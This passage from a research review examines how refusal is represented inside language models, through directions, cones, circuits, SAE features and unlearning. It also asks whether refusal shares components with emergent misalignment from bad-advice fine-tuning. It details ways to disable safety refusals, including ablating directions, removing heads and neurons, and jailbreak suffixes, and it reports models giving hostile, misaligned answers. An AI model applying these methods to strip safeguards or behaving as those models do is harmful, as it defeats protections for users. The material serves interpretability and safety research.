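In Gemma, the direction from the short-question recipe reversed an average of 96.2% of refusals of harmful content but only 35.0% of other refusals. One direction therefore seems to work fairly well for hate speech, crime and the other harm categories, but many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests seem to depend on something else. The gap was smaller in the other models. In Qwen, for example, the curated direction reversed 92.4% of refusals of harmful content and 75.7% of the rest.

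### How eleven directions can act as one control

An invented example shows how distinct directions and a single control can coexist. Suppose a unit vector *s* controls whether a model refuses. Each of 11 kinds of refusal also has a private unit vector *p*ᵢ, at right angles to *s* and to every other private vector. Each refusal direction is an equal mixture of the two:

*r*ᵢ = (*s* + *p*ᵢ) / √2

Any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they overlap only in *s*:

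*r*ᵢ·*r*ⱼ = (*s*·*s*) / 2 = 0.5

Adding *αr*ᵢ moves the activations by *α*/√2, or about 0.71*α*, along *s*, whichever of the 11 directions the researcher chooses. All 11 therefore have the same effect on whether the model refuses. The private part of each direction could still affect how the model words the refusal.

Ablation works differently. If an activation consists of *s* alone, removing *r*₁ gives:

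*s* − (*s*·*r*₁)*r*₁ = ½*s* − ½*p*₁

Half of the shared component is left, which might be enough for the model to keep refusing. Averaging all 11 directions preserves the shared part, which is the same in each, while the private parts point in different directions and mostly average out. The cosine between this average and *s* is √(11/12), or about 0.96, so ablating the average leaves 1 − 11/12 of the shared component, or about 8%. If the model refuses whenever more than a quarter of *s* is present, it will still refuse after one direction is ablated, but ablating the average will stop it from refusing.

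This example is an illustration and was not fitted to the data. The cosines between Gemma's directions range from −0.06 to 0.92, so the directions don't contain equal amounts of one shared component. The example also doesn't explain why curated prompts from one source outperform an even mixture in all three models. Finally, it predicts that a category's own direction will work well on that category, but Gemma's hate-speech direction did not work well on hate speech.

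### Refusal cones

The directions so far all come from averaging activations. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by optimisation in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights alone, to reduce a weighted sum of three errors:

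- the model fails to answer harmful requests when they ablate the vector
- the model fails to refuse harmless requests when they add it
- the model's predictions on harmless requests change when they ablate it

The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as, or better than, difference-in-means directions and had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the loss of accuracy from ablation was 40% smaller on average.

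They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A refusal cone consists of every combination of a few perpendicular vectors *b*₁ to *b*ₙ with weights that are zero or positive:

*λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, where every *λ*ᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one is positive

The weights can't be negative because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal. At each step, Wollschläger and colleagues computed the errors for the *b* vectors and for random directions between them, adjusted the vectors, and made them perpendicular again. To test a finished cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest sampled directions worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, and this decline began at fewer dimensions in smaller models.

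A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose one direction *s* controls refusal and lies exactly in the middle of a five-dimensional cone. Every direction in the cone then has a cosine of at least 0.45 with *s*, so adding any of them would increase refusal. Ablation is harder to explain this way, because removing one of the *b* vectors would leave 80% of *s* in place. But ablation might still work if a small reduction in *s* is enough to change the model's decision.

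Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for a stricter sign of separate mechanisms. Being perpendicular isn't enough, because later layers can mix what was separate in earlier ones. When they ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B, the later activations also extended less along the other. They call two directions *u* and *v* representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer *l*:

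cos(*x*⁽ˡ⁾, *u*) = cos(*x*⁽ˡ⁾ with *v* ablated, *u*), and the same with *u* and *v* exchanged

They added a penalty for violating this condition and looked for directions that came close to meeting it. They found several in each model. All of them removed refusal better than random vectors did, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not help in the same way.

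This is good evidence that refusal in these models has more than one component, but weaker evidence about what the components do. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction for the same target replies, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction, and they didn't match the directions to harm categories. Optimisation can also find a vector that disrupts refusal even if the model rarely uses it. To address this, they trained nonsense suffixes that reduced one of the independent directions when added to a harmful prompt, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But they had also trained the suffixes to elicit compliance, so reducing the direction may be only part of why they worked.

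### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A refusal involves at least two steps, recognising something about the request and declining it, and these might have different directions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* extends this to the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, where a harmfulness direction from the end of the user's instruction has a cosine of only 0.16 with a refusal direction from later in the process. But when both directions come from the end of the instruction, the cosine is 0.977, mainly because nearly the same prompts define them.

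In the same paper, Orion Reblitz-Richardson also tested what information the model uses to decide whether to refuse. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of matched requests that lead the model to opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied the activations along 1 to 16 directions associated with moral content from one request into its twin, then measured how much of the difference in refusal and in moral judgement transferred. Copying all 16 directions transferred 66% of the difference in judgement. For refusal, the transfer reached 27% with three directions and rose no further, while a single direction for harm transferred 33%.

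OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow harm signal and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. The evidence is not yet firm, because the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refuses only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, which leaves few refusals to explain.

By contrast, refusals in Llama-3.1-8B seem to draw on much broader moral information. Copying moral directions at a middle layer transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while copying harm alone transferred 59% of the refusal effect. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B favours a harm signal but is only correlational.

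This difference affects what else changes when a researcher removes refusal. In OLMo, ablating the refusal direction left the accuracy of moral judgements almost unchanged, at 0.73 compared with 0.75. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.60, while ablating random directions left accuracy at about 0.75. The extent to which the refusal direction overlaps with another ability can therefore vary considerably between models.

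### Political refusals

Some Chinese models decline to discuss topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, a kind of refusal unrelated to ordinary safety training. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared a political direction with a safety direction in five models. It derived the political direction from 24 politically sensitive questions and 24 matched controls, and the safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In four of the models, the cosine similarity between the two directions stayed within 0.07 of zero, except for a value of −0.14 in the early layers of Yi-1.5-9B.

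The exception was GLM-4-9B, where the cosine was 0.93 in early layers and close to zero in late ones. The early value fell to 0.16 with a broader set of political questions. In Yi, the cosine fell from 0.83 to 0.06 when the safety direction was computed from 120 prompt pairs instead of eight. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons. Joad and colleagues used about a third to half as many, but their directions were stable across samples.

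Frank's political direction separates sensitive topics from other topics, but a model can recognise a sensitive topic without refusing to discuss it. Yi never refused a political question in English, although its activations clearly distinguished the sensitive ones. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 political questions in English but refused some of them in Chinese. Frank calls the learned link between recognising a topic and choosing a response "routing". The near-zero cosines suggest that models recognise political sensitivity and harm in different ways, but they don't show whether the resulting refusals also work differently.

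In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the political direction eliminated refusals to discuss Tiananmen, but 39% of the responses then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor. When Frank subtracted the safety direction instead, 35% of responses were still plain refusals and another 23% were evasive. The model had originally refused nearly all these questions, so the safety direction seems to have had some influence despite being almost perpendicular to the political one. But Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times each activation's component along the direction, which reverses the component rather than removing it. Changes this large may have reduced refusal partly by damaging the model, and 15% of the responses after the safety intervention were incoherent.

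### Declining for lack of knowledge

Models also learn to admit that they don't know something. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these admissions with safety refusals using 213 groups of four prompts. The prompts in each group shared a topic and format. They were a question the model couldn't answer, a request it should refuse, and an answerable version of each. Subtracting the answerable versions gave one direction for missing knowledge and another for safety. Across three instruction-tuned models and three versions with extra refusal training, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

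They also report that each unit direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two. This follows arithmetically from the cosine, so it isn't additional evidence. Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

Classifiers transfer better from safety refusals to unanswerable questions than the other way around. A classifier that Son and colleagues trained to separate refused from accepted safety prompts also identified unanswerable questions with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unanswerable questions got only 58% to 63% on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing, whatever the reason, and then develops features specific to the reason in later layers.

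Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, added ambiguous questions to the comparison. They built pairs of prompts that differed as little as possible, for example by replacing a real novel in a question with an invented one. In Qwen3-4B, the most effective directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm had pairwise cosines between 0.09 and 0.19. These are small but well above chance, since cosines between random directions in this model are typically within about 0.02 of zero.

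Even so, steering along one direction often affected the other kinds of refusal. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, the model stopped saying that it didn't recognise an invented film character and named a fictitious actress in the role. Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction affected the other two kinds of refusal. The ambiguity direction changed how often the model admitted ignorance but did not change its refusals of harmful requests. Random vectors had no clear effect.

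Son and colleagues found a cosine of at least 0.70 between the refusal directions for missing knowledge and harm, while Itai and colleagues found 0.19. They studied different models, but the prompts probably matter too. Son and colleagues matched topic and format across both kinds of refusal, whereas Itai and colleagues matched them only within each pair and used questions for one direction and instructions for the other. Their two directions may also reflect different kinds of task. The cosine between two refusal directions therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts, and interventions are a better guide to whether the refusals share a mechanism.

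### What different refusals can share

The simplest explanation for most of these results is that different detectors activate a common late step. One detector might respond to harm, another to political sensitivity and another to an unfamiliar name. Each can have its own direction and still activate the same step, which means roughly "decline this request". Adding any of the directions would then produce refusals, as Joad and colleagues found, and weakening the common step could make a model invent an actress as well as answer a harmful question. Features specific to the reason for refusing seem to develop after this step and shape the wording, so it is not strictly the final one.

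In some models, a single direction probably doesn't account for every kind of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions, which suggests that the decision to refuse has several parts. In Gemma, an ablation that removes nearly all refusals of harmful content leaves most refusals of incomplete or impossible requests in place, so this second group may reach the output by another route.

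If the arrangement is roughly right, fine-tuning that damages one detector should weaken one kind of refusal, while fine-tuning that damages the common step should weaken many kinds at once, including some admissions of ignorance. Neither kind of damage would obviously lead a model to praise dictators in answer to an innocent question. A model that has lost its signal to decline would answer more requests, but something else would have to make its answers hostile.

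## Looking for shared components behind refusal and broad misalignment

A model's loss of refusal and its hostility in ordinary conversation could still be connected if the same attention heads, neurons or features contribute to both. To check this, researchers need to find the components behind each behaviour and compare them.

### Patching, ranking and replacement

Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to a behaviour. A researcher runs a model on a harmful request and records the component's output. The researcher then runs the model on a harmless request and inserts the recorded output, letting the model compute everything else as usual. If *m* measures how inclined the model is to refuse, the component's effect is:

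effect = *m*(harmless run with the inserted output) − *m*(harmless run)

One simple choice for *m* is the model's score for "Sorry" as the first word of its reply minus its score for "Sure". The two runs can also come from two versions of a model reading the same text. Patching then shows which components account for the difference that fine-tuning made.

Repeating this for every component produces a ranking of candidates, which must be tested together because components can have different effects together than alone. The next step is to replace the outputs of the top few components at once and see whether the behaviour changes. The matched random control replaces the same number of other components in the same layers, because changes in some layers disturb the output more than changes in others.

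An early post on the Alignment Forum, *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*, applied patching to individual attention heads. It identified six heads whose outputs on a harmful request, when inserted into a harmless one, roughly reproduced a refusal. Doubling their contribution made the refusal more explicit.

### Heads and neurons that refusal depends on

By 2024, other researchers had reported "safety neurons" and a small number of attention heads whose removal made models unsafe. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) review this work and argue that its search methods are slow and unreliable and tend to pick out isolated parts. They instead give every head and neuron an on–off switch and learn all the switches together.

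Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that can only be 0 or 1, so Yu and colleagues store a continuous number for each switch, round it when the model runs, and adjust it as though it hadn't been rounded. They train the switches on 100 examples and penalise large circuits. They use one set of switches to find the smallest removal that makes the model comply with harmful requests, and another to find a small circuit that can refuse on its own.

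In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%, and from 7.9% to 81.5% on a separate benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%, so the model lost some general ability but still worked. The main experiments don't include a control that removes a random set of heads and neurons of the same size. Random damage seems unlikely to make a refusing model competently answer harmful requests, but the control would help show how specific the circuit is.

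The circuit also isn't the only set of components whose removal disables refusal. Removing 0.32% of the neurons and no heads worked almost as well, with a success rate of 96.1%. Removing heads alone was less effective, reaching only 60.2% with 8.89% of them removed. Whether a refusal circuit overlaps with the components behind broad misalignment could therefore depend on which search found it.

Yu and colleagues also report that 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons are enough to produce refusal, because no harmful request succeeded when they ran only these components. This is weak evidence, since a model that has lost almost all its components might write nonsense, which would also count as a failed attack.

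### From particular harms to a general refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how some components of Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another, which a list of components doesn't show. They trained sparse features to stand in for the model's neurons, then estimated how strongly each feature contributed to later ones on a given prompt. One prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which together produce a toxic gas.

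They found that features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, feed into features that respond to harmful requests in general, which in turn feed into features that produce a refusal. The features for particular dangers mostly activate on the kind of text found in pretraining, while the general ones typically activate in a dialogue with an assistant. Sets of features trained only on pretraining data contained very few for refusal. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects them to a general response. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lee and colleagues similarly traced features in earlier layers that causally activate the refusal direction.

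This fits the idea of many detectors and a common late step, though that step doesn't look like a single switch. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced refusal, and they formed loose groups with different meanings.

Fine-tuning that changes the features for particular harms might affect both refusals and ordinary answers, since the model also uses those features outside assistant dialogues. Fine-tuning that changes only the general refusal features should mostly affect refusals. The tracing experiments didn't examine a misaligned fine-tuned model, so they can't show which of these changes happens.

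Some features behind a refusal may control only its wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) splits a small model's refusal direction into features for hedging, official language, politeness and apology, among others. Only one writes the opening token that carries the direction's causal effect. Fine-tuning that altered the politeness features could therefore change the tone of refusals and ordinary answers without affecting how the model detects harm.

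### Features that stay dormant

Backup components make these lists harder to interpret. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for SAE features whose removal makes a model answer harmful requests. For each request, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction and discarded those that barely changed the probability of "I" as the first word of the reply. Across all requests, this left 110 features in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B. Removing them made Llama give harmful answers to 70% of 861 requests and Gemma to 33%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

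77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on requests where they seemed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They concluded that some inactive features become active when others are removed, and help restore the refusal.

The meaning of the dormant features is less clear. In Llama, 74% of them activated on chat template tokens, nearly always the one that marks the start of the text. About 31% have descriptions related to punctuation or programming. But the dormant features seem to have some connection with refusal. When Prakash and colleagues forced them on in Gemma during a harmless question, the model replied, "Meditation is illegal and I will not answer your question."

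Patching one component at a time can miss backups like these. A head that looks irrelevant to refusal in an intact model might become important after fine-tuning weakens other heads. Refusal and broad misalignment could therefore share a mechanism even if the short lists of components found for each don't overlap.

### Testing one misalignment direction on other models

To look for shared components behind broad misalignment, Soligo and colleagues (2025) first compared directions. They extracted a difference-in-means direction for misalignment from each of several models with emergent misalignment. They had made all these models by adding low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to weights that otherwise stay fixed) to the same original model. Nadaf reports that the directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

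Soligo and colleagues removed one model's misalignment direction from every layer, which cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it from layer 24 alone cut them to 4%. They also removed the same direction from models trained on other data with other adapter set-ups. This eliminated 90% of misaligned answers in one case and 78% in another, so the direction from one fine-tune contributed to misalignment in the others.

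Nadaf found similar agreement between three published models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. An index of how closely their activation shifts agree was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. But Nadaf points out that Soligo and colleagues tested the direction only in models that were already misaligned. Soligo and colleagues inferred that the direction was already important for good behaviour in the original model, and they offered this as a hypothesis.

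Li and colleagues found that the agreement depends heavily on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, where the medical and insecure-code directions are nearly perpendicular, the medical and financial directions had a cosine of 0.77. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with one from a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music. When they rewrote the tastes as programming tasks, the cosine fell to −0.12. Even the direction from the same medical advice rewritten as code had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original. The rewritten data also produced less misalignment, which may have made the directions noisier, but noise alone is unlikely to explain why the values were consistently low across layers.

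Removing a misalignment direction found in one fine-tuned model can make another model's misalignment worse. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Li and colleagues don't compare this with removing a random direction, so it's uncertain how much of the increase came from the insecure-code direction in particular.

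### The angle between misalignment and refusal

None of these studies reports the angle between a misalignment direction and the refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026) made the closest measurement in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They compared the refusal direction with a compliant-persona direction, which they extracted by instructing models to be compliant or the opposite. The cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

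The negative sign means that moving towards the compliant persona also moves the activations slightly away from refusal. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. The relationship is therefore weak but much stronger than chance. We can infer little about emergent misalignment from it, because a compliant persona need not be malicious and this one came from prompts rather than fine-tuning.

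Knowing the missing angle between the refusal and misalignment directions wouldn't settle whether the two behaviours share a mechanism. In one of Soligo and colleagues' fine-tunes, the adapter's output vector had a cosine of 0.04 with the misalignment direction, yet they concluded that the adapter depended on that direction in later layers to make the model misaligned. A refusal direction perpendicular to the misalignment direction might also affect it in later layers.

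### Three heads in three misaligned models

Similar directions could still come from different components. Haseeb and Tahir tested this possibility in October 2026 on their medical, financial and sports models, all fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used 69 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. Fifty were for finding the attention heads, ten for checking the method and nine for the final tests.

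For each fine-tune, they computed a misalignment direction in every layer by subtracting the average activation on the 50 aligned answers from the average on the 50 misaligned ones. They chose layer 23 of 36 for the search because all three models had moved clearly towards their own directions there. They then patched each of the 368 heads in earlier layers from the fine-tuned model into the original, one at a time. A head ranked highly if patching it brought the original model's activation at the end of the prompt closer to the misalignment direction.

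The three heads that appeared in every top five were heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18. This overlap is not a coincidence, because if each top five were a random draw from the 368 heads, the expected number in all three lists would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. Even if the draws were limited to the 96 heads in layers 17 to 22, where all the top heads are, the expected number would be only about 0.014.

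To test whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir reverted five in each model, replacing their outputs with those from the original model on the same text. They generated 16 answers to each of the nine test prompts, and a judge model scored them for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent. For comparison, they reverted ten random sets of five heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set.

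| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no heads reverted | Five selected heads reverted | Five random heads reverted, average of ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Each selected set reduced misalignment more than any of its ten random sets. The models didn't become less coherent, so broken output doesn't explain the drop. The selected heads account for about three-quarters of the misaligned answers in the finance and sports models, but only about 40% in the medical model. In the medical model, the gap between selected and random heads was 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2).

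Nine prompts are a small sample, and they may not be typical. The same models gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of a wider set of 168 prompts, so the nine seem unusually likely to produce misaligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir didn't test the head replacement on the wider set.

The medical model also wrote all the answer pairs, both aligned and misaligned. This may have affected the search, though it doesn't directly affect the rates in the table, which come from newly generated answers. All three misalignment directions came from activations on the same 100 texts. Since the three models started out identical, they would probably represent those texts similarly whatever their fine-tuning, which could make both the directions and the head rankings look more alike.

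### Whether the shared heads do the same job

Finding the same heads in several lists doesn't show that each head does the same thing in every case. A transformer reuses its heads for many tasks, and Haseeb and Tahir cite work by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani (2026) in which circuits for different tasks overlapped substantially. A head that gathers information about the user's question, for example, could contribute to almost any answer.

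Haseeb and Tahir partly addressed this by transplanting the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune into another. They measured each model's preference *S*, which is the average log-probability per token of a prepared misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The share of the original effect that the transplant restores is:

recovery = (*S* with transplanted heads − *S* with reverted heads) / (*S* normally − *S* with reverted heads)

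For example, the finance model's average preference was 0.013 normally, −0.107 with its three heads reverted, and −0.037 with those heads' outputs replaced by the medical model's. The transplant restored 0.070 of the 0.120 drop, or about 58%. Calculating the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives 0.59. The other five pairings ranged from 0.83 to 1.19, where 1 means the transplanted outputs worked as well as the model's own. The heads therefore seem to carry much the same signal in all three models. However, the test used only the nine fixed answer pairs, so transplants may not have the same effect on answers the models write themselves.

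One possible explanation is simply that the three models started from the same weights. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a related effect in image classifiers. When two networks share an early period of training, which can be short, and then train separately, they end up in the same region of weight space, connected by a straight path along which the error stays low. Three fine-tunes of one chat model share all their pretraining and post-training and train separately only for the last few hundred steps, so it would be surprising if they had moved far apart.

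This limits how far the finding extends, because other model families, or the same model retrained from scratch, might use quite different heads. It is less of a problem for the shared-mechanism account, which says that a model already has a component connecting several traits before fine-tuning begins. That account would predict that fine-tunes with a common starting point keep using a component from it.

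Common origins also can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' medical and insecure-code models started from the same weights, yet their misalignment directions were close to perpendicular. The format of the data seems to matter, and all three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consist of advice. The heads they identified may therefore belong to a route specific to bad advice rather than one for broad misalignment in general. Fine-tuning the same model on insecure code and ranking its heads would test this.

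Haseeb and Tahir also trained a fourth model on good medical advice and reverted the medical model's five heads in it. Its preference between the prepared answers barely moved, from −0.151 to −0.147, so reverting these heads doesn't make every fine-tuned model prefer the aligned answer. But they didn't rank the heads in that model, which would be another useful comparison. The same heads might also change most when the training advice is good. In that case, models would use these heads to learn from advice in general, including the bad advice given to the misaligned models.

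### No component yet known to serve both

None of these studies found a component that contributes to both refusal and broad misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir didn't measure refusal. Yu and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests and general ability, but not hostility or deception in ordinary conversation. Their lists of heads can't be compared directly, because the studies used different models and a head's position in one model has no fixed counterpart in another.

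*When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a study of misalignment caused by reasoning, identifies refusal heads, which are attention heads that focus on the empty reasoning section a model produces when it answers without thinking first. Interventions on these heads indicate that they support refusal. The experiment measured whether the model refused or fulfilled a request, so it doesn't show that the heads also contribute to broad misalignment, such as hostile answers to innocent questions.

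Yu and colleagues' training experiment is also only indirectly relevant. Ordinary fine-tuning for helpfulness reduced a model's rate of harmless replies to dangerous requests from 95.0% to 89.3%, while a method that used the safety circuit kept it at about 94%. Their paper describes the method inconsistently, in one place as excluding the circuit from training and in another as training only the circuit. The training data was meant to make the model more helpful, so the experiment doesn't show whether protecting refusal components would prevent emergent misalignment.

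Researchers could test for shared components directly in a single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They could rank its heads by their effect on refusal and check whether the three shared misalignment heads come near the top. They could then revert the refusal heads in the misaligned fine-tunes to see whether hostile answers become rarer, and revert random heads from the same layers as a control. Patching the misalignment heads into the original model would show whether it stops refusing. If both interventions worked, the weak form of the shared-mechanism account would have much better support, although heads that carry information about which character the model is enacting could produce the same results.

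## Changing refusal or persona and measuring what else moves

Researchers don't need to find a shared component first to test whether refusal and other traits change together. In the sufficiency test, they change refusal and measure the other traits, or change another trait and measure refusal. They have done both.

### Training a model not to refuse in one domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to try to get them to answer requests on one subject while still refusing others, as the developer of a medical chatbot might want. They collected refusals from Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to prompts on the chosen subject. They then trained each model with negative preference optimisation, an objective that made those refusals less likely.

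Let *ρ* be the probability the model now gives to one of its old refusals, divided by the probability it gave before training. The loss for that refusal simplifies to:

(2/*β*) log(1 + *ρ*ᵝ)

Differentiating with respect to the refusal's log-probability shows how hard training pushes against it:

push = 2*ρ*ᵝ / (1 + *ρ*ᵝ)

At the start of training, *ρ* is 1, so the push is also 1. With *β* = 1, the push drops to 0.18 once the refusal is a tenth as likely as it was at the start. The push therefore weakens as refusals become less likely, which limits the damage to everything else the model has learned.

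The objective doesn't specify what the model should write in place of a refusal, so the training data contains no harmful answers, whereas the datasets that cause emergent misalignment contain many.

Mushtaq and colleagues did this for two subjects. For cybersecurity, they used 620 refusals from Mistral and 700 from Qwen, all to prompts from one benchmark. For safety, a looser category, they used 637 prompts that GPT-3.5 had selected from four public collections. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that each model refused. The last row covers harmless prompts, which a model should answer.

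| Test prompts | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity unlearned | Mistral, safety unlearned | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity unlearned | Qwen, safety unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
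| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| Harmless | 42.0 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 10.5 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a fairly narrow effect. Mistral almost stopped refusing cybersecurity requests but still refused nearly all the bias and toxicity prompts. Its safety refusals fell by 30 points, while Qwen's fell by only 7. If training had weakened a late step common to all refusals, bias and toxicity refusals should have fallen too. Training more likely changed how the models detect cybersecurity requests, or the link between detecting them and refusing.

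This matters for the shared-mechanism account because safety refusals do seem to share a common control. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating one direction suppresses the refusals that come from safety training, although even five dimensions did not reliably control refusal in general contexts. Yet training against cybersecurity refusals seems to have left most of that control intact, so fine-tuning does not necessarily move a shared direction.

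The effects of unlearning safety refusals spread much further. In Mistral, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell by 85%, more than the 61% fall in the safety refusals that training targeted. Bias refusals fell from 96.5% to 39.5%. Qwen also refused far fewer harmless prompts, so it seems to have become less inclined to refuse in general.

The breadth of the training data may explain some of this. The safety prompts come from general collections of harmful requests and probably cover many kinds of harm, so the safety intervention was less narrow than the cybersecurity one. The training method also differed for Qwen. Small trainable adapters were enough to unlearn cybersecurity refusals, but with safety refusals they led the model to write its refusals as code, so Mushtaq and colleagues retrained all its weights instead. A fairer comparison would use equally varied prompts and the same training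 method for both.

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but apart from a check of general knowledge on MMLU, they measure only refusal rates. Their bias test uses questions about religious groups from BBQ, a stereotyping benchmark. A model that stops refusing these questions might answer them fairly or unfairly, and the refusal rate doesn't show which. The experiment shows that some refusal rates fall together, but it provides no evidence about honesty or hostility.

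Persona selection could also explain the drops in refusal. A character who answers dangerous requests would probably answer many borderline ones too. But since the training examples contain no malicious answers, they are evidence for a permissive character, not a cruel one. Persona selection would then predict fewer refusals with little added hostility. The strong form of the shared-mechanism account would predict more hostility, because on that account the refusal direction also carries the other traits. Asking the retrained models innocent open-ended questions would help decide between the two accounts.

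The study also lacks a control that uses the same objective to suppress an unrelated kind of reply. Retraining a model to avoid 637 ordinary answers might also weaken some refusals, so the results can't show how much of the spread is specific to unlearning refusal.

### Restoring the other refusals

Mushtaq and colleagues then tried to limit the loss of refusals in other domains. While making the models unlearn safety refusals, they also trained them on refusals from those other domains and on harmless requests with ordinary answers. In Mistral, this brought the cybersecurity refusal rate back to 69.5%, slightly above its original level. The refusal rate for bias recovered only to 56.5%, and the rate for privacy to 18%.

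The same addition worked better with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers from a model without safety training. With the added examples, Mistral refused 96% of bias prompts, up from 45% without them, and 99% of cybersecurity prompts, up from 17%. It refused only 27.7% of safety prompts.

One model can therefore answer most safety requests while refusing nearly everything in two related domains. This counts against any version of the shared-mechanism account that requires the traits to change together. But the added examples may have taught the model distinctions it hadn't made before, so the result doesn't show that the original model kept these refusals separate. Developers who know which behaviours might shift can include examples of them in the training data to try to prevent it, though the mixed results for unlearning show that this won't always work.

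To find out whether the spread is predictable, Mushtaq and colleagues compared how the original Mistral represents different subjects. For safety and for cybersecurity, they took layer 5 activations on 200 prompts and found the direction along which the activations vary most. They then measured how closely prompts on other subjects align with that direction. The cybersecurity direction aligned most with safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped broadly with every subject. This matches the pattern of lost refusals reasonably well, except that toxicity refusals hardly fell in Mistral.

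The match is suggestive at best because it rests on only two interventions. It also has a simpler explanation than a shared refusal mechanism. Li and colleagues found that bad answers spread to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data, and refusals might disappear on those prompts too. Layer 5 probably reflects the subject of a prompt more than the decision to refuse it.

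### Removing refusal and scoring other traits

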